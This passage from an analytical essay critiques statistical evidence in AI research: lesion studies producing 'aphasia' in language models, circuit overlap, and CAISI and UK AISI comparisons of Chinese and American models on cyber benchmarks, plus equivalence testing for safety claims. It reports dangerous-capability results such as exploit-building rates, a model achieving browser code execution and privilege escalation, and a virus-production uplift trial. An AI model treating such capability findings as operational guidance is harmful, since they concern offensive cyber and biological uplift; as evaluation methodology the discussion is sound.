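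"Equal size" is also hard to define. Setting a whole matrix of weights to zero blocks everything that passes through it, while scattering the same number of zeros across the model weakens many matrices slightly. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that a component's output is rarely zero in normal use. Zeroing it can put the model in a state that never occurred in training, so performance may drop even if the component was unimportant. They prefer to replace the component's output with its output on a different input.

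### Artificial aphasias

*Aphasia* is a language impairment caused by brain damage. Roll and colleagues tried to produce its symptoms in five language models from three families, each with about a billion weights. They targeted seven kinds of matrix, four in *attention*, which lets a model draw on earlier words, and three in the *feed-forward network*, which processes each position in the text separately. Each time, they set between 25% and 100% of one matrix in one layer to zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked the damaged models' answers for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning or repeated phrases.

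For each of 360 combinations of model, layer and severity, the researchers subtracted the symptom rates after attention lesions from those after feed-forward lesions. They averaged the differences for each of the 21 symptoms, then combined the averages into one distance, the square root of the sum of their squares. The distance was 3.73 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.45 to 5.66 and p = 0.0004. The largest difference was in unclear meaning, which was 2.7 points more common after feed-forward lesions.

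This effect is small, about as large as the change from one severity level to the next. A classifier that used the symptoms to predict which kind of matrix was damaged had a balanced accuracy of 55% on models left out of its training, compared with 50% by chance.

The p-value also treats the 360 combinations as separate pieces of evidence, although many are neighbouring layers of the same model. Averaging within each model first gives p = 0.091, and averaging within each family gives p = 0.333. Both tests reverse the signs of the differences in every possible pattern and count how often the distance is at least as large as the real one. Reversing all the signs at once never changes the distance, so the original pattern and its full reversal always count. The lowest possible p-value is therefore (1+2)/(1+32) = 0.091 for five models, which have 32 patterns, and (1+2)/(1+8) = 0.333 for three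 families, which have eight. The results went in the same direction in every model and family, but neither test could have produced a significant result.

The finding weakens when only symptoms that raters agree on are included. A strict reliability filter leaves 11 symptoms, cuts the distance by more than half to 1.54 points, and raises p to 0.052. The smaller distance matters more than p crossing 0.05. Four of the six symptoms that Roll and colleagues highlight as more common after feed-forward lesions fail this filter. A looser filter that keeps 12 symptoms leaves the distance at 3.50 points, so the drop is not mainly due to having fewer symptoms.

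A second AI rater, Gemma 4, scored a subset of the answers and found a distance of 9.9 points, close to Gemini's 9.2 on the same answers. But the raters disagreed about which symptoms each kind of lesion made more common. Their patterns of differences had a cosine similarity of −0.38, where 1 means the same pattern and −1 the opposite. Simple text measures that need no rater, such as the share of repeated words, also differ between the two kinds of lesion. So the lesions probably do change the text in different ways, but the labels are too unreliable to show which language abilities they affect.

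The comparison with random removals is much smaller than the main study. In one model, the researchers zeroed the key matrix, one of the four attention matrices, in the first 13 layers and compared this with three random removals of the same number of weights. Zeroing the key matrix cut the average answer length by almost 90%, while the random removals left it unchanged. The modified t-test gives a p-value between 0.001 and 0.002, depending on which standard deviation formula the researchers used, but the permutation test can only give 0.25.

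The symptoms differ less clearly between the targeted lesion and the random removals. At least one symptom appeared in 80% of answers after the targeted lesion and 83% after the random removals. When Gemma 4 rescored the answers, 10% (2 of 20) were off-topic after the targeted lesion, compared with 1.7% (1 of 60) after the random removals.

Roll and colleagues also paired feed-forward lesions with attention lesions that changed the model's next-word predictions by a similar amount. The symptom profiles within a pair typically differed by 28 points, but it is hard to tell whether that is a lot without similar pairs of two attention lesions. Another of their checks suggests that much of the difference could be noise. In one model, zeroing a different random 75% of the same matrix changed the symptom profile by 13.5 points on average, while switching from the key matrix to a feed-forward matrix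 changed it by 17.3.

A single lesion may cause no symptoms in a larger model. Damaging one layer of a model with seven billion weights produced no detectable symptoms, but damaging several at once did. A model can therefore keep an ability after losing a component that normally contributes to it, because other components make up for the loss.

Among texts that speech-language pathologists had labelled, 50 of 306 human samples fitted the template for a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 samples from damaged models did. The researchers conclude that human aphasia probably reflects how the brain is organised rather than anything inherent in language.

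### Lesions found by searching

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searches for lesions that produce a particular type of aphasia in a model. People with *Broca's aphasia* speak in effortful fragments, and people with *Wernicke's aphasia* speak fluently but make little sense. A classifier trained on patients' speech estimates how closely a model's answer resembles each type. The search ranks attention heads, small units within the model's attention layers, by how much removing each one raises the score for the chosen type. It removes them in that order until the classifier gives that type a probability above 0.5, then restores any heads whose removal wasn't needed to pass that threshold.

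The search reached its target in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. But a search can succeed by chance, without finding a mechanism. If removing a random set of heads had a 2% chance of producing a Broca-like answer, trying 100 random sets would produce at least one such answer 87% of the time. A fair reference sample would include as many random sets as the search tried, but none of the study's eight comparison methods removes heads at random.

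Testing the lesions on new prompts is a good alternative because the search could not adapt to them. Each search used one of two tasks, telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The researchers then tried the Broca and Wernicke lesions on the other task and on five other prompts. Only one of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia. The lesions still damaged language in general. The models typically got 4 of 15 short comprehension and repetition items right, compared with 8.5 before the lesions.

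The Broca and Wernicke lesions also overlapped. For the same model and task, they typically shared 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, and total overlap was three times what chance would produce. When removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too (median rank correlation 0.93). This is evidence against separate mechanisms for the two types of breakdown, although it comes from the same answers the search used to find the lesions.

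*Steering* worked better on new prompts than lesions did. The researchers subtracted a model's average internal activity while it read healthy people's speech from its activity while it read patients' speech, then added the difference to an intact model as it wrote. The classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 steered answers, compared with 1 of 139 answers from the same models with lesions.

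The study also shows why random baselines matter. Removing the direction for the relevant type of aphasia from a damaged model's activity stopped 53 of the 54 lesions from producing the target impairment, but removing a random direction stopped 50 or 51. The first result therefore doesn't prove that the direction caused the impairment. In most cases the answer became scrambled rather than normal speech.

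Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) also searched over many settings in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*. They added noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images, and had it name pictures from a clinical test. They sorted the responses into seven categories, including correct answers, related words ("moth" for "butterfly") and invented words. For 97.8% of 278 stroke patients, they found a setting that matched at least six of the patient's seven category counts to within normal retest variation.

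They had 4,000 settings to choose from, each with 50 random draws of noise, or 200,000 runs for every patient. To make the test fairer, they drew only five settings at a time and compared them with five artificial profiles, each built by drawing the seven counts independently from the model's results. The real settings matched 34.9% of patients on at least six categories, and the artificial profiles matched 25.8%. On at least five categories, the artificial profiles did slightly better, at 63.4% compared with 62.7%. Some of the real settings' advantage could come from the fact that real counts always add up to 175, the number of pictures, while independently drawn counts won't unless they are rescaled.

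Yang and colleagues also added noise only to the units that responded most to naming. This changed the share of patients matched by about one percentage point. The result doesn't suggest that those units are a separate naming mechanism, but it doesn't rule one out either, because a match is too easy to obtain when it is chosen from thousands of runs.

### Do models and patients fail on the same pictures?

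A model could make the same proportions of errors as a patient but on different pictures. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, compared error rates picture by picture. It used 175 pictures, 88 patients and about 37 million naming attempts by LLaVA under different kinds of damage.

The researchers argue that people choose a word and then assemble its sounds, while LLaVA produces fragments of text and has no stage for assembling sounds. They therefore predicted that patients and the model would make errors in choosing a word on the same pictures. They expected no such match for *formal errors* (real words that sound like the right one, such as "mat" for "cat") or for invented words that sound nothing like the right one. The results followed this pattern, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50 in six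 of eight categories, but 0.110 for formal errors and 0.084 for unrelated invented words.

With 10,000 random shuffles of the pictures, the smallest possible p-value was about 0.0001. All six correlations had p < 0.001, so they would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests, which the researchers did not apply. The group had already found that the damaged model rarely makes formal errors, so its prediction about them was not blind. Its prediction about unrelated invented words was new, because the earlier study had counted them together with invented words that sound like the target.

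Six significant correlations and two non-significant ones do not show that the two groups differ, just as a deficit on one task and none on another does not establish a dissociation. If we treat the correlations as independent, the difference between 0.32 and 0.110 has a p-value close to 0.05, while the difference between 0.50 and either of the two low correlations is clear. With 175 pictures, the true correlation for formal errors could be as high as about 0.26.

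Even a strong match would not prove that people and models choose words by the same mechanism. For example, patients and models might both struggle with uncommon words, but for different reasons.

### Tracing the circuits for grammar and reasoning

Hanna and colleagues instead looked for *circuits*, small networks of connections inside a model that can do a task almost as well as the whole model. They were testing a proposal that language models, like human brains, might separate *formal* abilities, such as grammar, from *functional* ones, such as reasoning and factual knowledge. For each task, they ranked connections by their estimated effect on performance and kept the fewest that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance.

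They did this for five formal and five functional tasks in each of five models with two to eight billion weights. One formal task was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and one functional task was naming a country's capital. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in either. This overlap is 0 for circuits with no shared connections and 1 for identical ones.

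| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median share of performance recovered by the other task's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 11% |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 14% |
| One of each | 0.11 | 1% or 5%, depending on direction |

Overlap was low between all the circuits, formal and functional. If models had a single network for formal language, the formal circuits would overlap heavily with each other and hardly at all with the functional ones. Differences in circuit size partly explain the low overlap. The circuit for verb agreement contains 0.71% of a model's connections on average, and the circuit for remembering the colours of objects contains 3.00%, so their overlap could not exceed about 0.24 even if the larger contained the smaller.

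Nearly all the overlaps were still significantly higher than the overlap between circuits made of randomly chosen connections. Two random circuits that each contain 2% of the connections would have an overlap of only about 0.01. This baseline is easy to exceed, because real circuits have to carry information from the input to the output, and random connections usually don't. All the circuits also included every feed-forward block. But leaving out the connections common to all the circuits lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10, so those connections don't account for all of the overlap.

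The last column of the table comes from running one task's circuit on another task. The two groups did separate on this measure, although even circuits from the same group recovered little of each other's performance. The separation was clearer when Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole components or individual neurons instead of connections. They consider this measure informative because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most, while overlap counts every connection equally.

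Formal tasks may share important mechanisms without sharing most of their connections. If a model became bad at verb agreement but stayed good at reasoning, the damage could be limited to the agreement circuit. Researchers would need to test other kinds of grammar before concluding that the model had lost a general mechanism for grammar.

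## How do government evaluations support claims that a model lags in one domain?

CAISI and the UK's AISI have published several comparisons of Chinese models with American ones, and some conclude that a model is furthest behind in cyber or software. The comparisons give good evidence that particular models score below particular rivals. But CAISI's announcement on DeepSeek V3.1 and the later reports from both institutes include no test of whether a model's shortfall is abnormally larger in one domain than in another.

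### From scores to a lag in months

CAISI built its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 in five steps:

1. Run the model and a few named rivals on nine benchmarks, and report most scores with a standard error.
2. Fit a one-parameter item response model, using 15 benchmarks and 35 models for overall ability.
3. Put ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten.
4. Plot ability against release date, and draw a straight line through each country's frontier models. A model counts as frontier if it beat every earlier model from its country.
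5. Find when American models reached the tested model's ability. The time since then is its lag.

In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI weighted five domains equally when it estimated overall ability. A model that is weak only in cyber gets a somewhat lower estimate, but the estimate does not show which domain lowered it. For GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted a separate item response model to the cyber tasks. Each fit has its own zero point, so subtracting one ability estimate from the other does not measure a selective weakness.

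The shaded band around CAISI's trend line shows where the line itself could plausibly be, not how far individual models scatter around it, so a model outside the band may still be ordinary for its release date. Testing whether a model is unusual would require a prediction interval, which is wider.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag more simply, by finding an earlier closed model with results similar to an open-weight model's and counting the months between the two releases.

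### DeepSeek V3.1 and the largest gap

In September 2025, CAISI said that DeepSeek V3.1 trailed the best American model most in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved "over 20% more tasks". CAISI's later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking lists V3.1's scores beside those of GPT-5, Opus 4 and gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The last two columns here are calculated from those scores.

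| Benchmark | Domain | Best of the three US models | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gap in points | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Cyber | 73.5 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 1.43 |
| CVE-Bench | Cyber | 66.7 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 1.24 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 66.7 | 54.8 | 11.9 | 0.50 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 77.6 | 14.3 | 1.19 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 86.2 | 5.6 | 0.58 |
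| GPQA | Science | 86.9 | 79.3 | 7.6 | 0.55 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge | 87.7 | 82.2 | 5.5 | 0.43 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 90.2 | 89.0 | 1.2 | 0.13 |

Cyber has the largest gaps in both points and log odds. Software does not stand out on this list, because the SWE-Bench Verified gap is smaller than the OTIS AIME gap in points and smaller than the gaps on three science and mathematics tests in log odds. CAISI's ranking of software may be based on other tests, since its September evaluation also used another software benchmark, Breakpoint.

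The largest gap may still be within the normal range. To check, we can average each model's log odds on the two cyber tests and subtract its average on the three science and knowledge tests. The difference is −2.13 for V3.1, −1.18 for GPT-5, −1.44 for Opus 4 and −1.48 for gpt-oss. The unstandardised difference test gives t = −4.1 and a one-tailed p-value of 0.03, which indicates a dissociation for V3.1 relative to the other three models. But this result depends on the scale and the comparison tests. The p-value rises to 0.07 in percentage points, and to 0.13 in log odds when cyber is compared with mathematics instead of science and knowledge.

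The difference is also negative for the other Chinese models on the list, at −1.98 for Kimi K2 Thinking, −2.28 for DeepSeek R1-0528 and −2.80 for the original DeepSeek R1. This suggests that the four Chinese models shared a relative weakness in cyber, though three of them come from one developer. The data don't show that V3.1's weakness was unusual when compared with all six other models (p = 0.35).

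### DeepSeek V4 Pro has an American model's profile

CAISI estimated V4 Pro's overall ability at 800 ± 28 points and that of GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, at 749 ± 46 (95% confidence intervals). If the two errors are independent, the difference is 51 ± 54 points, so the evidence does not show which model is better. V4 Pro is clearly below Opus 4.6 (999 ± 27) and GPT-5.5 (1,260 ± 28).

CAISI noted that on some reasoning and agent tests, V4 Pro did worse than DeepSeek's own report implied. These included PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond (a cyber test), and ARC-AGI-2 (an abstract reasoning test). CAISI has no ARC-AGI-2 score for GPT-5.4 mini.

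| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (imputed) | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench | 44% | 41% | 60% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 92% |

V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini trail Opus 4.6 by almost the same amounts on the cyber and software benchmarks. The simplest explanation is that these benchmarks separate strong models from weaker ones more sharply than the science and mathematics tests do. One comparable American model isn't enough to prove this, but it is a reason to doubt that V4 Pro has a special weakness in cyber and software, even though it looks selectively weak there when compared with Opus 4.6 alone.

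The cyber score is also weak evidence because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and *imputed* the rest, using an item response model to predict V4 Pro's results. The predictions assume that V4 Pro would succeed on the skipped tasks as often as its estimated ability implies. If it had unusual trouble with those tasks, the imputed score would not reflect it.

### What a lag in months measures

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In cyber, CAISI judged it similar to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber, so cyber was one of its better domains.

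The benchmark scores seem to show the opposite. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 was 24 points below the average of the three American references, compared with 6 points on FrontierScience. Both descriptions can be true because the American frontier in cyber advanced very quickly. According to UK AISI, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever observed. A model that matched the February frontier in June was therefore only four months behind, but still far below the April models.

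The same gap in CAISI's overall ability scores can convert to very different numbers of months. CAISI judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old, so GPT-5's score was presumably near 800 points. Opus 4.6 came out about six months after GPT-5 and scored 200 points higher. GPT-5.5 came out about two months after that and scored another 260 points higher. A 200-point shortfall therefore equals six months at the earlier pace but about six weeks at the later one. In both cases, the weaker model's odds of solving a task are about a third of the stronger model's.

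A straight trend line smooths out such jumps, so the lag also depends on the period the line covers. The 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's ability matters much less, because it equals about half a month of progress at the average rate of 58 points a month over those eight months.

The choice of test can change the estimated lag by several months. UK AISI used 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated company network called The Last Ones that takes 32 steps to attack. CAISI also assessed GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) dates that assessment to 17 September. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* puts the estimated lag at around four months, while Barry puts the same model six to seven months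 behind on Epoch AI's cyber index.

| Model | What the evaluators measured | Closest earlier US model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability (US) | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks (UK) | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones (UK) | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability (US) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ability (US) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
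| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks (UK) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones (UK) | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber ability (US) | Not given | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber index (Epoch AI) | Not given | 6–7 months |

Both institutes matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 in cyber, and the match is more credible because they used largely different tasks. UK AISI's headline lag of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 well, but it leaves out V4 Pro's result on The Last Ones. V4 Pro scored below Sonnet 4.5 on that test, and Sonnet 4.5 was already behind the cyber frontier when Anthropic released it seven months earlier.

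UK AISI also reports that GLM-5.2 matched its comparators at all four difficulty levels of the short tasks. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level. A score at that level could have a standard error as high as 18 points, so similar scores there are weak evidence of equal ability.

UK AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few of them. It also says that a model may stall in a network because it lacks the cyber skill for the next step or because it cannot sustain a long plan. A planning weakness would not be specific to cyber and would also appear in long software projects. UK AISI tested nothing outside cyber and warns readers not to draw conclusions about other capabilities.

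Some readers still treat a gap in one domain as a gap in general ability. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Barry's estimate for GLM-5.3 is also six to seven months, but it covers only cyber.

A lag measured in cyber alone can't show how far American companies lead Chinese ones in AI generally, and that matters for policy. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and no one had a clear answer.

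### Kimi K3 and references chosen for their cyber skill

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench and the American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

These percentages include partial progress toward an attack, not only successful attacks. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes exploitation as a series of steps, from executing a faulty line of code to taking full control of the target. The benchmark awards up to 16 flags for each of 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 therefore earned an average of about 5 flags per flaw, and the American models about 12.

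The gap is widest at the highest level, running code of the model's choice on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. With no successes in 41 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval puts Kimi K3's true success rate below 9%. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

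This is strong evidence that Kimi K3 is worse at these tasks than the leading American models, but much weaker evidence that it is abnormal, because the evaluators chose the reference models for being good at cyber tasks. The three American references in the GLM-5.2 report averaged 45.3% on ExploitBench two weeks earlier. Assuming the set-ups were comparable, the modified t-test against those three would give Kimi K3 a one-tailed p-value of about 0.2.

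The assessment covers only cyber, so it cannot show that Kimi K3 is weaker there than in other domains. Even its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone. UK AISI and CAISI widened the confidence interval on that estimate to reflect the smaller number of tasks, but the interval does not account for the possibility that Kimi K3 is worse at attacking browser software than at other kinds of hacking.

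The Decoder suggests why Kimi K3 might lag specifically in cyberattacks. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of training the model by distillation from an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a distilled model would be trained on few examples of such work. It could then match American models on general benchmarks while lacking their skill at exploits.

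The mechanism is plausible, but one would also expect a generally weaker model to get a low cyber score on a benchmark that separates models sharply. Researchers could test the idea by comparing Kimi K3 with models of similar overall ability that nobody suspects of distillation. Distillation should leave Kimi K3 further behind on tasks that Anthropic's filters block than on equally difficult software tasks that the filters allow.

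A low score in this domain can also change quickly. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai says it kept the same base model and expanded only the later stages of training. Anthropic, a competitor, also found large gains. Kumari's (2026) *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56.

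### Two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 8 July, but 24.4% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3, published on 23 July. Z.ai also reported 24.4% for GLM-5.2 in August, though this may not be independent confirmation, since Z.ai could have taken the number from the joint assessment.

For the first score, CAISI rewrote the benchmark to run in Inspect, UK AISI's testing framework. It allowed 300 messages per task and turned on AutoNudge, which Anthropic says prompts a model to wrap up near the limit or to continue if it stops too early. The joint assessment does not describe its ExploitBench software, message limit or AutoNudge setting, so its readers can't tell whether the set-ups differed.

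AutoNudge alone is unlikely to explain the difference. A blog post, *ExploitBench* (2026), reports that Mythos Preview scored 9.90 out of 16 (62%) on the public leaderboard with the feature and 9.55 (60%) without it. If AutoNudge also helps GLM-5.2, turning it off should have lowered GLM-5.2's second score, but that score was the higher of the two.

CAISI's rewritten version is a more likely cause. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on that version with AutoNudge on, about 5 points below its leaderboard score. GLM-5.2 would probably score higher too if the joint assessment used the original software.

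CAISI reports a standard error of 0.9 points for its GLM-5.2 score, which makes a difference of 3 points look too large for chance. But the standard errors for all four models match, to one decimal place, what one gets by treating every flag in three runs as a separate test. That would be 41 × 16 × 3 = 1,968 independent results:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.214 \times 0.786}{1968}} = 0.009$$

The flags are not independent, because a model that earns the highest flag has usually earned the lower ones. Repeated runs on the same flaw are also related. If a model's average score varied from flaw to flaw with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error for new flaws of the same kind would be about 3 points, more than three times the published figure.

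Both GLM-5.2 scores come from the same 41 flaws, so the choice of flaws can't explain the 3-point difference between them. Noise between runs could explain some of it. The difference is small compared with the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models, but it is large enough to distort close comparisons between scores from different reports.

### What the evaluation methods guard against

CAISI committed to its benchmark suite before it saw V4 Pro's results, so it could not choose tests to make the model look bad. However, it could still choose which results to highlight. One chart in the evaluation shows only the benchmarks in the suite on which V4 Pro lags, and a reader who saw only that chart would overestimate the model's weakness.

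Private benchmarks such as PortBench are unlikely to be contaminated, but they complicate comparisons between domains because all of CAISI's science and mathematics benchmarks for GLM-5.2 are public. If training on public questions had inflated a model's science and mathematics scores, the model would appear especially weak in software. V4 Pro's software results are consistent with this possibility, since it trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 16 on PortBench. However, PortBench may simply be better at separating strong models from weaker ones.

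CAISI checked its installation of GLM-5.2 by reproducing Z.ai's own scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics test. This makes a serious installation error unlikely. But both are question-and-answer tests, so the matching scores are only weak evidence that CAISI's set-up allowed the model to show its full ability on long tasks that require tools, where the gaps were largest.

For those tasks, CAISI used a standard agent program and limited each run on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond to one million weighted tokens. An output token counts as 1, a new input token counts as 0.23, and each input token the model processes, including repeats, adds another 0.02. A run with 300,000 output tokens, one million new input tokens and 20 million total input tokens would use 930,000 weighted tokens. A model that reasons at length could get a low score partly because it reached the limit before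 finishing.

UK AISI found some evidence that token limits matter little for short tasks. The open models still matched the same closed models when it raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks. But it did not try to tune its set-up for the open models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Costs can also differ under equal token limits. One full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with V4 Pro.

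Both institutes switched off the external filters on American closed models for the capability tests. This is appropriate for measuring what the models can do, but the scores don't describe the versions the public can use. CAISI left each model's trained refusals in place, but GLM-5.2 never refused on the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI used to check for refusals, so refusals probably don't explain its low score on ExploitBench.

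CAISI has only two benchmarks in most domains, so it can't easily separate a weakness in a domain from a weakness on one test. But it has results from 35 models, and could look for selective weaknesses directly by estimating each model's ability from the cyber tasks and again from all the other tasks, then subtracting the second estimate from the first. If the differences for 34 reference models follow a normal distribution, the remaining model's difference would have to be about 1.7 SDs below their average to reach a one-tailed p-value of 0.05. The reference models would still have to be comparable in overall ability, or the analysis would have to adjust for it.

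## What would justify a claim that a model is safe because it is weak in one domain?

CAISI's results from 35 models might show that one model is abnormally weak at cyber for its overall ability, but that alone would not make the model safe. GLM-5.2 scored 24 points below the American models on ExploitBench, yet it completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps in UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. To justify a safety claim, the evaluator has to show that the model's ability is below the level at which it could cause serious harm, however it compares with other models.

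The burden of proof also changes, because missing an ability that exists is the more harmful mistake. Evaluators testing for a deficit assume that the model is ordinary until the data show otherwise, but when testing for safety they should start by assuming that it is dangerous.

### Seven challenges and no successes

Developers publish a *system card* with each major model to report its abilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Irregular, a security lab that tested the model's cyber skills. GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

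If a model fails all of $n$ independent tasks, the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model fails all seven tasks in a domain, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is still 35%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. Even a 1% success rate may be too high, because an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

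OpenAI's own experts gave the model more resources, letting it use up to 64 helper agents and work for more than a day. It found a way to run its own code through the official release of a widely used browser, and it gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system. The two results are compatible because the targets were different, but Irregular's result alone would have been weak evidence that the model couldn't attack hardened systems.

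Comparisons with reference models can mislead in the same way. With three references, the modified t-test misses a true gap of 2 SDs about two thirds of the time. If "no significant difference" counted as evidence of safety, evaluators could make almost any model look safe by testing it less.

### Choosing a margin in advance

An *equivalence test* removes this advantage. The evaluator first chooses a *margin* $M$, the smallest difference that would matter, and assumes that the true difference between two models is at least that large. The evaluator can call the models equivalent only if the data rule this out in both directions. For a 5% false positive rate, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference, from $L$ to $U$, must lie inside the margin:

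$$-M < L \quad\text{and}\quad U < M$$

A 90% interval is enough because it leaves 5% at each end, and the true difference can't be beyond both limits at once.

GLM-5.2 scored half a point higher than Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond, and each score has a standard error of 2.0 points. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −4.2 to 5.2 points. With an equivalence margin of 5 points, an evaluator could not call the two models equivalent in science, even though an ordinary significance test would find no significant difference between them. A margin of 6 points would support calling them equivalent, but only if the evaluator had chosen it before seeing the scores.

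A *non-inferiority test* checks for a difference in one direction only. Medical researchers use it to show that a cheaper drug is at most slightly worse than the standard one. For a hazardous ability, the evaluator reverses the direction to show that a new model is at most slightly *more capable* than models already judged acceptable, so only the upper limit on the difference matters.

Suppose three models judged safe to release scored 40%, 44% and 48% on a test of hazardous biology. Their mean is 44% and their SD is 4 points. The evaluator decides in advance that a new model may score up to 5 points above the average for such models. The new model scores 46%.

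1. The modified t-test gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.35, so the new model's score is not significantly higher.
2. The upper limit for the model's distance from the population mean is the observed gap plus $t \times s/\sqrt{n}$, where $t$ cuts off the top 5% of a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. Here it is 2 + 2.92 × 2.31 = 8.7 points.
3. This is above the margin of 5, so the evaluator cannot make the safety claim.

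With ten references that had the same mean and SD, the modified t-test would give nearly the same p-value (0.32), but the upper limit would be 4.3 points, so the model would pass. With only three references, the new model would have to score below about 42%, less than the references' average, to show that it is no more than 5 points above the population mean.

The formula uses $s/\sqrt{n}$, as the one-sample t-test does, because here the evaluator wants to know the model's distance from the mean. The calculation treats 46% as the model's true score. If that score had a standard error of 2 points, the upper limit with ten references would rise to about 5.9 points, and the model would fail again. The evaluator would then need more test items as well as more references.

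### A biology trial that found no significant effect

The margin has to come from a judgement about harm, and a trial of AI help in the laboratory shows how much that judgement matters. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models' safety classifiers were off.

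The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters, and also with AI more than doubling it. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate.

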